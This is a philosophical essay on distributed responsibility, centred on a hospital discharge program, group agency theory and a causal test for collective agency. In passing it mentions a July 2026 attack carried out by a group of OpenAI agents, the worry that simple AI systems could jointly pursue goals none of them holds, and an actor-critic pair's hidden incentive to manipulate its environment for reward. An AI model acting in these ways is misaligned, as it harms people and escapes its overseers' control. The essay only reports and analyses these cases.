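Hanson's other argument is practical. In a program called Tierra, small pieces of code copied themselves and competed for computer time. Parasites evolved, then hosts resistant to them, and the programmer could not predict any of it. If a system like Eurotransplant learned in a similar way, Hanson thinks it would eventually be impossible to separate the contributions of people and machines, and only the whole could be held responsible. That may be true of their contributions to a particular decision, but it would still be possible to find out who put a learning system in charge of allocating organs and who was supposed to watch it.

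### Responsibility in the relations

Kropp and Renner (2026), in *Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility*, develop a related view from child psychiatry. They call action that people and machines produce together "co-agency," and they argue that responsibility arises in the relations among those people and machines and cannot be assigned to separate actors.

Their example, a composite drawn from two research projects, is a boy called Noah who learned to wash his hands carefully at the start of the pandemic and later could not stop. His family considers a wristband that measures skin conductance and heart rate variability and prompts him to use techniques from therapy when his stress rises. The therapists understand little of how the device processes its data and have little control over it. The family may learn from the alerts which situations upset Noah and start avoiding them,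 which would make his anxiety worse. The goals of the treatment also partly change as everyone adapts to the wristband.

The example shows how a treatment could go wrong without anyone intending it, but someone could still take charge. A therapist, for instance, could have the task of checking whether the family has begun to avoid things. Kropp and Renner concede that people can deliberately change technology while technology cannot change itself, which is hard to reconcile with a wristband that may adjust its own thresholds. They also say that the actors who authorise the introduction of AI are not themselves AI, and that the decisive moment is the organisation's decision to bring it in. At the hospital, three people made that decision by vote.

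They also warn that therapists, technicians and families may each assume that someone else is responsible. Their guidelines are meant to counter this by, for example, keeping designs open to revision and keeping users able to decide without the device, much as pilots practise landing without autopilot. The hospital could occasionally have nurses plan discharges without the program. But somebody would have to organise that, so the guidelines bring back the separate actors whom the theory was supposed to replace.

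A similar issue arises with one person and one machine. Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues, in *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, treat a person and the AI that extends her thinking as one coupled system. They say the AI can enlarge her abilities as a moral agent or undermine her autonomy and so reduce her responsibility. For example, a program could enlarge a nurse's abilities by reminding her of an overlooked infection, or undermine her autonomy by leaving her no time to disagree. *Extended cognition, personal responsibility, and relational autonomy* (2010) examines whether such wider systems could bear responsibility in addition to individuals or in their place. The nurse would be excused only if the system bore responsibility in her place.

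### Using the system to find the people

The philosopher Deborah Johnson and her co-authors also regard artificial agents as socio-technical systems, but draw almost the opposite conclusion. In their view, someone who looks only at the software overlooks the people who designed, tested, bought and maintained it, and may then decide that no human is responsible. Describing the whole system is a way to identify those people. For a self-driving car with no one at the wheel, they include the people who decided when it was ready for the road.

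Johnson and her co-authors apply this to a robot that finds its own way around a hospital to deliver remote care. The engineers have to test it, the hospital has to train its operators, and the buyers have to make sure it doesn't conflict with the hospital's other procedures. With the bed program, someone should have checked whether a cut-off that falls under pressure conflicted with a guideline that tells busy nurses to follow the advice. Listing the tasks this way helps an investigator identify who was responsible for each one and which were not done.

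Hanson cites Johnson in support of his view, because an earlier paper she wrote with Thomas Powers says that human and computer behaviour can become too closely integrated to separate when ascribing responsibility. The two positions can be reconciled, because it is usually possible to say whose job it was to test the program, even if nobody can say how much the program contributed to a discharge. Kropp and Renner complain that Johnson's later work with Mario Verdicchio overlooks how often people behave automatically. A nurse in January may well have accepted recommendations by habit. That is a reason to ask who let the habit form, but it does not make the program partly to blame.

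Sven Nyholm, another philosopher, describes people and machines as collaborators of unequal rank. An automated car pursues goals and obeys traffic rules, but people set its goals and can stop or update it, and it cannot discuss the reasons for what it does. He compares this to an adult and a child who rob a bank together on the adult's initiative. The child holds the gun and does most of the work, but the adult supervises and is responsible. A bed program shares no plan with the nurses and is closer to a tool, so "collaboration" may be too strong a word for it, but the supervising role matters in both cases.

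Nyholm would look for the most responsible people by asking who supervises the machine, who can stop it, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to observe it, and who broadly understands how it works. At the hospital, the committee can suspend the program, the company chose how the cut-off behaves, the nurses see the patients, and the engineers understand the scores. Nobody coordinates these different people. The nurses and the company each collaborate separately with the program but barely deal with each other. Nyholm admits that such cases are hard, and his approach applies only to machines that people can still control.

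### Four tests for a boundary

One way to draw the line is to include everyone who could have changed the outcome. This brings in the committee, the company and whoever schedules operations, and helps identify people who can prevent a repeat. But it includes too many people when many had the power to help. For example, a finance minister or a billionaire could have paid for more beds. If the investigator includes only people who could have guaranteed safety, the test includes too few, and would leave out Amber in the lakes example.

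Alternatively, she can ask whose decisions pass through one procedure. The committee votes, the guideline turns the vote into instructions, and the staff carry them out. The program is part of the system because the guideline makes its advice part of every discharge. The company is not, since its engineers had no part in the vote and answer to their own managers. This test fails when the procedure on paper differs from the one in use. If the company could change the cut-off overnight without asking the committee, it would be setting discharge policy inside the hospital, whatever the contract said. A hospital might also hand discharge decisions to a contractor to keep them out of its own procedure.

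Asking who benefits is less reliable. The hospital gained free beds and the company earned its fee, which may explain why neither looked hard at the risk. But the patients who got those beds also benefited, and it would be absurd to hold them responsible. The nurses gained little, yet some may have been careless. It is fair to make people who benefited share the costs, but their benefit is only weak evidence that they acted.

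The remaining test is whether someone can be made to answer for the harm. Chopra and Singh (2018), in *Sociotechnical Systems and Ethics in the Large*, point out that accountability does not depend on tracing the cause. A patient can hold a hospital accountable for a loss of privacy even if an untraceable attacker caused it. Accountability also does not imply blame. In another example, a regulator calls a lender to account because its algorithm rejects worthy black applicants, then finds that the lender was neither negligent nor aware of the problem.

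This test works well for a patient who wants an explanation, since the hospital has an address and a director. It misleads when the people who made the decisions are hard to reach. A supplier could put its riskiest product in a small subsidiary that closes after the first complaint, which would leave only the hospital inside the system's boundary. The test also depends on which bodies the law already recognises, and whether those include associations of people and machines. It works poorly for AI agents that nobody can reliably count or identify.

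These tests serve different purposes, so they can place the boundary differently. An investigator who wants to know whether the system is an agent should start with the decision procedure, because an agent needs some way of reaching decisions. She can then use the control test to check that the system inside the boundary could have acted differently. In the hospital case, the boundary includes the hospital and its installed program, and she judges the company and the health service separately. Benefit and answerability are more useful later, when she decides who should pay for the harm and who should explain it.

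### A system wide enough for any harm

A sceptic will object that anyone free to choose the boundary can always find a system wide enough to contain the harm. If the hospital seems blameless, they can add the supplier, then the health service, then the voters who wanted lower taxes. Chopra and Singh draw the boundary about as widely as anyone could. In Victor Hugo's *Les Misérables*, Jean Valjean steals bread to feed his sister's family, and both stealing and letting them starve would be wrong. Chopra and Singh decline to judge Valjean and instead fault the novel's French society for putting him in that position.

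That can be a fair criticism of a society's rules. It is hard to read as blame, because French society had no way of considering Valjean's case and no one could call it to account as a whole. Stahl (2023), in *Embedding responsibility in intelligent systems*, finds the same difficulty with AI. He treats intelligent systems as ecosystems of overlapping organisations, people and technologies that affect one another, and he believes this explains their harms better than looking at a single firm or device. But whoever bears responsibility must normally be aware, rational, responsive to reward and punishment, and able to change things. Stahl thinks an ecosystem is unlikely to meet these conditions and concludes that it cannot be held responsible. He uses "responsible ecosystem" to mean one that establishes who is answerable for what happens in it.

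The sceptic is therefore right about blame, but an investigator can still use a wide boundary to explain the harm and look for remedies. When assigning blame, she should ask whether anyone would have drawn the same boundary before the harm occurred, or would draw it to give credit. People might well praise the hospital for a good year, but nobody would have praised the hospital, its software supplier and the taxpayers as a single body.

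She should also be able to name the decision that a wider boundary would add. On the facts so far, including the health service would add a budget but no decision about how the hospital discharges patients. If she found a letter from the service ordering every hospital to clear a fifth of its beds by noon, she would have good reason to include the service.

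## Testing whether the system is an agent

Once the investigator has drawn the boundary around the hospital and its installed program, she needs to know whether the people and machinery inside it act as one agent. If they don't, "the hospital sent 40 patients home too early" is only shorthand for what a committee, some nurses and a program each did. Most philosophers have tried to answer this by examining how a group reaches its decisions. A recent proposal from computer science is to test how the group responds when something changes, without examining its internal workings.

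### Decisions that belong to the organisation

The philosopher Peter French argued in 1979 that a corporation can act intentionally because it has an internal decision structure. As Fourie (2026) explains in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, this structure consists of an organisational chart, which shows who has authority over what, and a set of decision-making rules. Some of the rules let people recognise when somebody has acted for the corporation's reasons and not just her own. Together, the chart and the rules combine the intentions and acts of many individuals into one corporate decision.

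An observer can describe the same event in two ways. When the finance officer raises her hand at the committee's meeting, she is casting a vote, perhaps because she wants to go home. Under the committee's rules, the three raised hands are also the hospital's approval of the program, and the hospital's reason is the one recorded in the minutes, that the summer trial went well. If the same three people had only praised the program over dinner, the hospital would not have approved it.

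French's critics object that the chart often doesn't match how people in a firm decide. Suppose the head of information systems had signed the contract before the committee met. An investigator who relied on the chart would then wrongly attribute the decision to the committee. This is a good reason to study the structure people used in practice, but it doesn't refute French, because a hospital where one manager settles such matters also has a decision structure. A bigger limitation of French's view is that an organisation could follow its rules perfectly and still decide at random, with no goal and no regard for the facts.

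Christian List and Philip Pettit's theory of group agency, as Fourie reports it, sets three conditions for agency. An agent needs states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and the capacity to interact with its surroundings based on both. The hospital seems to meet these conditions. Its bed counts, patient scores and committee findings represent how things are, although no single person has to know them all. It aims to free beds without endangering patients, and the guideline turns its decisions into discharges.

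The "on the basis of" requirement is the hardest to satisfy. If one office collected figures on patients who had to come back but never sent them to anyone who could change the guideline, the hospital would have a record of the danger that didn't affect what it did. Mission statements are weak evidence of goals for a similar reason. An investigator learns more from what the hospital gave up when it had to choose between safety and free beds.

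A crowd in a public square lacks most of this. When it starts to rain, everyone may run for the same shelter, but only because each person wants to stay dry. Pettit (2003) makes a similar contrast using opinion polls in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*. A poll might find that the population wants lower taxes, more spending on defence and more spending on everything else. Each individual's views could still be consistent, so it would be unfair to accuse the population of contradicting itself. A political party with the same programme would be ridiculed, because people expect a party to notice contradictions in its policies and remove them.

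The same goes for a firm. If it announces in March that it will close its oldest factory and in June signs a ten-year lease on the building, a shareholder can ask which it means, and somebody in the firm has the job of settling the matter. Nobody in the crowd in the square has that job, though this can change if the crowd appoints stewards and votes on where to march. According to Fourie, the philosopher Virginia Held also used such a decision procedure to separate groups that can be morally responsible from those that can't.

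People can also act together more fully than the crowd running from the rain and still not form a group agent. On the philosopher Michael Bratman's account, two people share an intention to do something if each intends that they do it, each intends it partly because the other does, and both know all this. Pettit thinks such awareness is not enough for group agency. The members might all understand that the group's view is whatever most of them vote for that day, but the group could then hold one view on Monday and contradict it on Friday. He requires a group agent to keep its judgements and intentions reasonably consistent over time, or to revise them when they conflict.

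### The discursive dilemma

That requirement can force a group to disagree with its own members. In a variation on the hospital case, suppose the committee may approve the program only if it is accurate and the staff can catch its errors. The members disagree as follows.

| Member | Is the program accurate? | Can staff catch its errors? | Approve it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of information systems | Yes | Yes | Yes |
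| Physician | Yes | No | No |
| Finance officer | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes, 2–1 | Yes, 2–1 | No, 2–1 |

The committee rejects the program if it votes only on the last question. If it instead votes on the two premises and applies the rule to the results, it approves the program, although two of the three members would reject it. The results conflict because a different majority supports each premise, and only the head of information systems belongs to both.

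The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager identified this pattern in courts. In one of Pettit's examples, three judges must hold a defendant liable if his negligence caused the plaintiff's injury and he owed the plaintiff a duty of care. With votes like the committee's, the defendant wins if the judges count votes on liability and loses if they count votes on the two conditions. Pettit calls the general problem the discursive dilemma, because it can arise wherever a group tries to base its decisions on reasons.

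The committee could avoid the problem for a while by never voting on reasons. But Pettit argues that a group with a lasting purpose will eventually face it, because its past decisions limit what it can consistently decide next. For example, a party might vote in March against raising taxes, in June for spending more on defence, and in September for spending more on other programmes. One member would pay for defence by cutting other programmes, another would cut defence to pay for other programmes, and a third would raise taxes to pay for both. Each member's plan is coherent, but the majority votes commit the party to spending more on both without raising taxes.

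A group must therefore either follow its members on every question and risk inconsistency, or sometimes overrule them to stay consistent. Requiring unanimity would avoid this choice but leave the group unable to decide many pressing questions. Pettit expects groups with a purpose to choose consistency, since members and outsiders would soon stop taking an inconsistent group seriously. Such groups will usually let earlier judgements stand and accept what follows from them.

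They can also reopen an earlier judgement. Once the committee found that most members opposed approval, it could have asked again whether nurses would catch errors in a busy month. Approving the program anyway would also have been consistent, but going back would have been much safer. The physician doubted the staff and the finance officer doubted the program. Each was outvoted, but if either was right, approval was a mistake. A chairman who declared the program approved after the two 2–1 votes would have followed the procedure but ignored most of the committee's worries.

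### What a rejected judgement shows

When the committee votes on premises, the hospital judges that the program should go ahead, even though most committee members do not think it should. The gap was wider in the workplace vote on safety measures, where the group approved a pay cut that every member opposed. Pettit points out that when the chair announces such a result, the group has an intention that no member has yet. The members then form their own intentions to carry it out, partly because the group has decided.

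This rules out the view that a group believes whatever most of its members believe. It does not show that the committee has a mind independent of its members. Pettit accepts that two groups whose members are alike in their judgements, their relations and their willingness to follow a procedure must also be alike in their collective judgements. He adds that a group has no senses or memory of its own, and that its beliefs are yes-or-no verdicts without degrees of confidence, so the hospital cannot be uneasy about the program while approving it, although its members can.

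The table does not show that the committee is an agent, either. A committee that settled every question by drawing a card would often reach verdicts its majority rejected, and nobody would call it an agent for that reason. A reasoning committee, by contrast, uses its findings as grounds for later decisions. One vote is too little evidence of this, so the investigator needs a series of decisions in which an earlier finding could have constrained a later one.

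Most of the people inside the boundary never voted. On Pettit's account, members can still endorse a procedure by going along with it when they could object or leave. A nurse who follows the guideline without complaint endorses the committee's role in this limited sense. Her consent is weak if she would lose her job for objecting, but the hospital can still act through her, much as it acts through staff who carry out a policy they disagree with.

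How a group agent could begin is also a puzzle. Townsend (2013) argues in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency* that it is hard to see how a set of people could start reasoning as a group unless they already formed an agent. The answer is easy for a hospital, because a board or a government set up the committee and gave it rules before it made any decisions. The puzzle is harder for groups that form without a founder, so a test that doesn't depend on finding a procedure is useful for them.

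### A test of behaviour

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) proposes a test that replaces a detailed account of a group, covering every member, with a simpler account containing one actor who pursues a goal. If the simpler account still correctly predicts what the group does when someone changes the members or their circumstances, it makes sense to treat the group as a single agent. One reason for the test is the worry that several simple AI systems might together form an agent with goals that none of them has. The test could also cover cases such as the July 2026 attack by a group of OpenAI's agents.

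At the hospital, the detailed account would describe the nurses, the program, the guideline and the committee. The simpler, single-actor account might be that the hospital wants free beds and will accept some risk to patients to get them. This account would predict more cautious discharges if the hospital opened 20 more beds, or if an insurer began fining it for every patient who had to come back. If the fines changed nothing because the program and the nurses kept to the same rules, the single-actor account would have failed. Changes like these matter because almost any account of a group's goals will fit a month in which nothing changes.

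The formal version uses a causal model with two layers. Object variables represent what happens, such as a discharge or a readmission. Each object variable has a mechanism variable, which represents the rule that produces it. For a decision, the mechanism is the decision-maker's policy. A policy counts as an agent, relative to a chosen utility function U, if it responds rationally to U whatever the other mechanisms are. Jørgensen and colleagues mostly define rationality as "best response", which means that the policy must give the highest expected value of U when the other mechanisms are held fixed.

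Two translations connect the detailed model with the simpler one. The first, τ, turns detailed outcomes into outcomes of the simpler model, for instance by adding up individual discharges. The second, ω, turns a change to the detailed mechanisms into a change to the simpler ones. Write V for the outcomes of the detailed model and V* for those of the simpler model. For every change y that ω covers, including no change at all, the simpler model must satisfy:

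distribution of τ(V) after y = distribution of V* after ω(y)

If a model has several equilibria, the whole set of resulting distributions must match. The group then counts as one agent if the single decision-maker in the simpler model is an agent with some utility function U.

Members who share a goal do not automatically count as one agent. Jørgensen and colleagues illustrate this with a small game, adapted here to two wards that both want smooth patient transfers. Each ward can use a paper form or an electronic one. Each gets a benefit of 1 if both use paper, 2 if both use the electronic form, and 0 if the forms differ. If one ward uses paper, the other does best to use paper too, so both can get stuck with paper. A single agent in charge of both wards would choose the electronic form. The detailed model, which treats the wards as separate actors, therefore has an equilibrium that the single-actor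 model lacks, so the two wards are not one agent under best response.

The result changes if each ward assumes the other will adapt to its choice. Both then pick the electronic form, as a single agent would. Whether a group is an agent on this test therefore depends on how its members reason about one another, as well as on what they want. A hospital and its supplier could both want safe discharges and still fail to act as a single agent.

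### The actor and the critic

The clearest example of a group with a goal of its own comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. A common design, the actor-critic algorithm, has two parts. The actor chooses an action, which affects the state of the surroundings and, through it, whether a reward follows. The critic predicts the reward each action will bring. The actor aims for a high prediction and the critic for an accurate one, so neither aims directly at the reward.

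Suppose there are two actions, 0 and 1, and two states, 0 and 1. Let s₀ and s₁ be the chances that each action leads to state 1, and r₀ and r₁ the chances of a reward in each state. The critic's best prediction for action a is

(1 − sₐ) × r₀ + sₐ × r₁

and the actor takes the action with the higher prediction. With s₀ = 0.3, s₁ = 0.6, r₀ = 0.2 and r₁ = 0.8, the predictions are 0.38 for action 0 and 0.56 for action 1, so the actor chooses action 1. If someone lowers r₁ to 0.1, the predictions become 0.17 and 0.14, and the actor switches to action 0.

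A single actor who wanted the reward itself would compare the same numbers and make the same choices. Because this holds for all values of s and r, Jørgensen and colleagues can prove that the single-actor model is a valid simplification. It also explains how the pair can have an incentive to manipulate the state, since the right state brings more reward, even though a standard check finds no such incentive for either part. Other researchers suggested in 2023 that the pair could be viewed as one agent but did not explain why this was legitimate.

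The proof assumes that the critic predicts as well as possible. If the critic kept predicting 0.56 for action 1 after the reward had changed, the actor would keep choosing the wrong action, and the pair would no longer behave like one agent seeking reward. Similarly, the bed program scores patients and the nurses mostly act on the scores. Together they will behave like an agent that pursues safe discharges only if someone corrects the scores, or the way nurses use them, based on what happens to the patients.

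### When a group cannot be an agent

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove a result that can rule agency out. Everything is an agent in a trivial sense, because any behaviour maximises a utility function that gives every outcome the same value. Even a brick is perfectly rational by this standard. To exclude such cases, they call an agent non-trivial only if its policy differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms.

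The theorem concerns a simpler model in which every possible change corresponds to some change in the detailed model. The single decision-maker in that model cannot be a non-trivial agent if two conditions hold:

- Each of the underlying parts that make up the decision follows a fixed rule, which would stay the same however the other mechanisms changed.
- The simpler model keeps apart all the different circumstances that feed into the decision.

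A fixed rule can still respond to events. The bed program lowers its cut-off when more people are waiting, but its formula stays the same. Suppose early discharges led to so many readmissions that they filled more beds than they freed. A hospital that wanted free beds would send fewer patients home early, but the program would lower its cut-off as more people waited and mark even more patients as ready to leave. If the nurses also followed the guideline whatever happened, the program and the nurses would meet the first condition.

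Without the second condition, a system could seem to change when it hasn't. Suppose nurses always keep flu patients longer than accident patients, but the simpler model records only that a ward is full. In a winter with more flu, the hospital would seem to have become more cautious about full wards, even though everyone was following the same rules. A model that also recorded the kind of patient would avoid this mistake.

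Real nurses would probably not be so rigid, so the theorem applies more easily to software than to people. Failing to meet its conditions also does not show that a group is an agent. The investigator can still use the theorem by checking whether anyone inside the boundary would have changed the rules once they stopped serving the hospital's purpose. If the committee reviews results and can suspend the program, the hospital as a whole may be an agent even when the program and the wards alone are not.

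### Five countries and 1,000 citizens

To see how well a single-actor account can predict a large group, Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on how much to pollute. A citizen benefits from her own country's pollution up to a point and suffers from the world total. If her country's pollution is q and the world total is Q, her utility is

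aq − bq² − dQ²

where a, b and d differ from person to person. The researchers changed people's taste for pollution by lowering a, as a tax or a campaign might, and calculated the new equilibrium.

In the simpler model, each country is one agent with a utility function of the same form, Aq − Bq² − DQ². Its best choice is

q = A/(2B) − (D/B) × Q

so a country pollutes less when the total goes up. The researchers estimated D/B for most of the voting rules by changing only the citizens of other countries and watching how the country responded. They then trained a neural network on 1,000 sets of changes to translate the citizens' new preferences into a value of A/B for each country. They tested the predictions on 500 further sets and compared them with a baseline that simply predicted no change in pollution. The errors below are mean absolute errors, added across the five countries.

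| Voting rule | Error of the single-actor model | Error of the baseline | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule uses payments to give citizens an incentive to report their preferences honestly, then picks the pollution level with the highest total utility for the country's citizens. That total has the same form as the country's assumed utility function, so the single-actor model was bound to fit, and the remaining error comes from the estimation. The median vote is a more informative test because the model was not guaranteed to fit, yet the error still fell by almost 90%.

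Under the random dictator rule, a randomly chosen citizen of each country decides for the whole country. The single-actor model did worse than the baseline here, even though this rule makes a country most like a single person, since its goals on any given occasion are exactly the dictator's. But the goals change with every draw, so what the country did last time does little to predict what it will do next. Much of the error is due to chance, as the large baseline error suggests.

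The good results are weaker evidence of agency than they look. The network could use the preferences of all 1,000 citizens to set each country's value of A/B, and for any five pollution levels there are five values of A/B that reproduce them exactly. A model this flexible could fit a voting rule under which countries had no sensible goals, provided the outcomes followed a pattern the network could learn. A harder test would let each country's goal depend only on its own citizens and then check whether the model predicted that country's response to changes abroad. Jørgensen and colleagues offer the simulation as a proof of concept and say they chose simplicity over realism.

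### Objections

Many philosophers think that saying what a group wants is shorthand for saying what its members want. Kirk Ludwig defends a version of this view. Pettit quotes an earlier version from Anthony Quinton, who held that saying the industrial working class is determined to resist anti-union laws just means that all or most industrial workers are. According to Fourie, H.D. Lewis argued shortly after the Second World War that only individuals act, and that respecting individuals requires people to say so.

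Quinton's account works for the working class, but not for the committee, whose decision to approve the program conflicts with what most of its members want. A sceptic can repair the account with a longer paraphrase of the decision, in which three people voted in certain ways on two questions, under a rule they accepted, and the rule led to approval. Pettit more or less grants that some such paraphrase exists when he concedes that the group's judgements depend on its members. But the paraphrase doesn't include the claim that the members wanted the program approved. Even on the sceptic's view, the investigator can't find out what the hospital decided by asking people what they wanted.

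Referring to the group can also explain decisions better than referring only to its members. If all three members left and their successors treated the committee's old findings as settled, the hospital would probably go on making similar decisions. An explanation that referred only to individuals would have to be redone for the three new people. List argues that social scientists cannot make sense of firms, courts and states without representing them as agents with goals, and he takes this as a reason to think they really are agents.

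Manuel Velasquez, another critic of corporate agency, is not persuaded by such explanations. According to Fourie, he holds that actions always originate in a corporation's members, even though the corporation shapes what they intend. He thinks people have real intentions because they have conscious minds, whereas a corporation has only "as if" intentions, either because it resembles a person in some way or because the law has chosen to treat it like one. Pettit replies that there is nothing inherently mental about brain tissue either, so what matters is how a thing is organised. That seems right for agency in the modest sense of pursuing goals. The lack of a conscious mind may matter more to whether the hospital can deserve blame.

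Predictive success could also be too easy to achieve. Jørgensen and colleagues mention a jazz band, a shoal of fish and a market of buyers and sellers as groups that people might see as agents, yet it would be strange to ask a shoal to explain itself. They reply that treating something as an agent with a constant goal produces neither false nor informative predictions. The non-triviality requirement rules out the emptiest cases, but someone could still watch what a group does and then invent a goal to match.

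An investigator can guard against this by specifying the system's supposed goal before looking at the evidence, and by comparing the account that treats the system as a single actor with a serious rival. At the hospital, "the staff and the program simply follow their rules" is a better rival than "nothing will change." Both accounts predict more discharges when people are waiting, but their predictions differ once early discharges start causing the crowding.

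The investigator may also predict well what a system will do without noticing that someone else controls it. If the company controlled the cut-off, the hospital could appear to be pursuing free beds when the company was pursuing them through it. Pettit notes that some philosophers deny real intentions to anything that works by remote control. The investigator would notice the company's control only if she asked what happened when it changed its mind.

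Finally, a group may be an agent for only one purpose. Pettit accepts that a group usually forms judgements only about the matters its members organised it to handle, and on the behavioural test, agency is always relative to a particular goal and a standard of rationality. The hospital could act as one agent in allocating beds while having no view about how its nurses divide their holidays. This limits what a finding of agency permits. If one nurse ignored a patient's obvious fever, the hospital's agency over bed policy would not turn her mistake into a decision by the hospital.

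### What an investigator should look for

The investigator can begin with the minutes of several meetings, not only the one where the committee approved the program. She should look for cases where the committee used earlier findings to settle later questions, and for cases where it noticed a conflict and went back to resolve it. She can use interviews to check whether the people named in the minutes made the decisions. If each decision reflected only the views of whoever attended that day, that would count against agency.

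She then needs to trace where the information about results went. Any count of the patients who came back matters only if it reached a person who could change the guideline, the cut-off or the number of planned operations. She can't rerun January with more beds, so she will have to use changes that have already happened, such as a new ward, an earlier flu season or a warning from the inspectorate. Before she checks the records for each change, she should write down what a hospital with the supposed goal would do and what a hospital following fixed rules would do.

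Her findings also determine which events she can treat as the hospital's own acts. If the committee disbanded after approving the program and nobody else reviewed the results, the approval was the hospital's act, and the January discharges were a consequence of rules it had left running. If the committee met every month, saw the number of returning patients rise and kept the cut-off where it was, the hospital was still making decisions in January, including the decision to leave the rules alone.

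## Testing whether the agent can deserve blame

Even if the investigator finds that the hospital as a whole decided how to allocate its beds, the hospital could still be the wrong kind of agent to blame. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, points out that a thermostat fits a simple definition of agency, since it registers the temperature, has a target and switches the heating on or off to reach it. A cat is a much more capable agent, but it can't consider whether scratching a visitor was fair. Similarly, the hospital might be good at freeing beds but unable to consider whether it is wrong to free them by sending sick people home.

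### Pettit's conditions

In "Responsibility Incorporated" (2007), Pettit gives three conditions that make an agent fit to bear responsibility for a choice:

- The choice is significant, because the agent could do something good or bad, or right or wrong.
- The agent can judge its options in those terms, and has access to the evidence it needs to do so.
- The agent has enough control to choose on the basis of those judgements.

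The cat fails because it can't judge what it does. A man having a seizure may know that it is wrong to hit a bystander, but he can't control his arm. For Pettit, an agent that cannot make moral judgements at all, or cannot act on them, is exempt from blame. An agent that could have done both, but only with difficulty, has an excuse, which reduces the blame without removing it. The January crowding gives the hospital a poor excuse at most, because in summer, when it had time to think, it chose to rely on the program.

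### How an organisation could meet them

The hospital clearly faced a significant choice, since relying on the program could endanger patients. It is less clear that the hospital could judge that choice morally, but a group can form a judgement on any question its members put to it. If someone had asked the committee whether it was acceptable to discharge sicker patients when the hospital was full, the committee could have debated and voted on the question. The hospital would then have made a moral judgement in the same way it judged the program accurate.

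Pettit calls an agent "conversable" if people can challenge it with reasons and get reasons back. For example, a patients' association could write to the hospital about the falling cut-off, and the hospital could defend the rule or change it. *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List 2021) mentions ethics committees and compliance departments as evidence that firms can do this. These are weak evidence by themselves, because a compliance department may exist only to keep the firm out of court. The investigator would learn more from a case where the hospital gave up money or beds because it thought a practice was wrong, even though the practice was legal.

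An organisation that never discusses right and wrong can still meet the condition if nothing stops it from doing so. A committee whose written remit limits it to cost and accuracy is a harder case. If nobody else at the hospital could raise the moral question either, a strict reading of Pettit's conditions would exempt the hospital, and so reward it for being badly designed.

List and Pettit reply that blame can help an organisation become responsible, much as parents treat a teenager as slightly more responsible than he is so that he becomes more responsible. That could justify a regulator in treating the hospital as responsible, but it does not show that the hospital deserved blame in January. List also proposes that society license powerful organisations in high-stakes settings only if they have procedures that make them fit to bear responsibility. He says that if the company whose ferry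 sank in 1987 had no such procedures, it should never have been allowed to run a ferry.

### Controlling what a member does

When a nurse sends a patient home, she makes the decision and signs the form. If she controls the discharge, the hospital seems to have nothing left to control.

Pettit answers with the example of water boiling in a closed flask until the glass cracks. A particular molecule hits the glass at the point where it gives way, but the boiling made it almost certain that some molecule would. Similarly, the guideline made it almost certain that some nurse would discharge a patient whom the program had marked as ready. If the nurse on duty had called in sick, her replacement would probably have followed the same advice. On this account, the hospital controls the discharge by arranging for some member to carry it out, and the nurse controls it by carrying it out.

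List reaches a similar conclusion by asking what made the difference. He holds that an agent has control only if it has real alternatives and its own intention makes the difference to what happens, which excludes reflexes and spasms. The investigator can apply this by changing one thing at a time. She first imagines another nurse under the same guideline, and the patient still goes home. She then imagines the same nurse under a guideline requiring a senior doctor's approval whenever the cut-off has dropped, and the patient may well stay. So the hospital's policy made a difference, and it mattered little which nurse was on duty.

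The nurse's decision also made a difference, since her patient would have stayed if she had refused. She and the hospital can both control the same discharge, and Pettit accepts that members can be responsible for carrying out a group's decision.

His comparison with molecules is weakest on this point, because people can refuse to comply. If every nurse had ignored the guideline, it would have had no effect. An organisation's control therefore depends on what it does when members don't comply. A hospital that notices when staff ignore its guidelines and retrains or replaces them has fairly firm control over its discharges, while one whose guidelines go unread has very little. If a nurse discharged a patient to free the bed for a friend, the hospital would not have controlled that act on either account, though it might be at fault for failing to check.

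Pettit's condition also requires that the hospital's moral judgements be able to change what it does, which takes more than obedient staff. Suppose an ethics committee concluded that the falling cut-off was unfair to frail patients, but nobody with power over the guideline read the committee's minutes. The hospital would then have made a judgement it could not act on. In the case as described, the committee that approved the program could have decided in one meeting whether the winter risk was acceptable and what the staff should do about it, so the hospital appears to meet all three conditions.

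### Why the blame is not just the members' blame

The argument so far leaves open whether the hospital's blame is only its members' blame added together, since a group does nothing unless its members act. List agrees that a group's acts depend on its members, but he denies that they are therefore the members' acts. He compares members to parts of a body. A woman who throws a stone needs her cerebellum to coordinate the movement, but she is the one who throws it. List adds that this would still be true if a device that was itself an agent took over the cerebellum's work.

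The comparison shows that contributing to an act is different from being its agent. It does not excuse members who contribute knowingly, and List doesn't claim that it does. In his view, members can be responsible if they knowingly and voluntarily carry out the group's acts, authorise them, or design the organisation. At the hospital, the nurses carried out the policy and the committee members authorised it. The designers include whoever gave finance and information systems seats on the committee but did not give one to a nurse.

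List then argues that no general rule divides all of a group's responsibility among its members. If members were responsible only when their votes decided the result, nobody would be responsible for a decision that passed by a wide margin. Holding members responsible only for results they voted for fails too, because the discursive dilemma makes it possible for a group to reach a verdict that no member favoured. List suggests that the NESS test could deal with wide margins, and Braham and van Hees would add that members can sometimes block a bad verdict by voting tactically. So his argument rules out some simple formulas but doesn't prove that any responsibility is left over in a particular case.

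Pettit's judgement condition gives a better reason to think that some blame remains for the hospital after its members' blame is counted. The condition requires an agent to have access to the evidence it needs. Perhaps no single member was badly at fault for failing to connect the information in the manual with what the nurses knew. But the hospital had access to both and could have connected them, so it has a weaker excuse than any of its members.

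Harm that no individual is to blame for does not by itself show that the hospital is to blame, because storms and freak accidents can also do harm for which nobody is to blame. The hospital deserves blame only if it meets the conditions, however much people want someone to blame. The philosopher Hein Duijf suggested to List that someone who finds responsibility gaps unacceptable could also respond by changing the standards for individuals.

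### Who originates the act

Manuel Velasquez, who thinks that corporations have only "as if" intentions, also denies that they can be morally responsible. In his view, a person is responsible for an act because she forms the intention and carries it out with a body that she directly controls. Any plan a corporation has is in its policies, but employees, who have their own intentions, carry it out with their own bodies. He holds the employees responsible because they originate the act, and he worries that blaming the corporation lets guilty people hide behind it.

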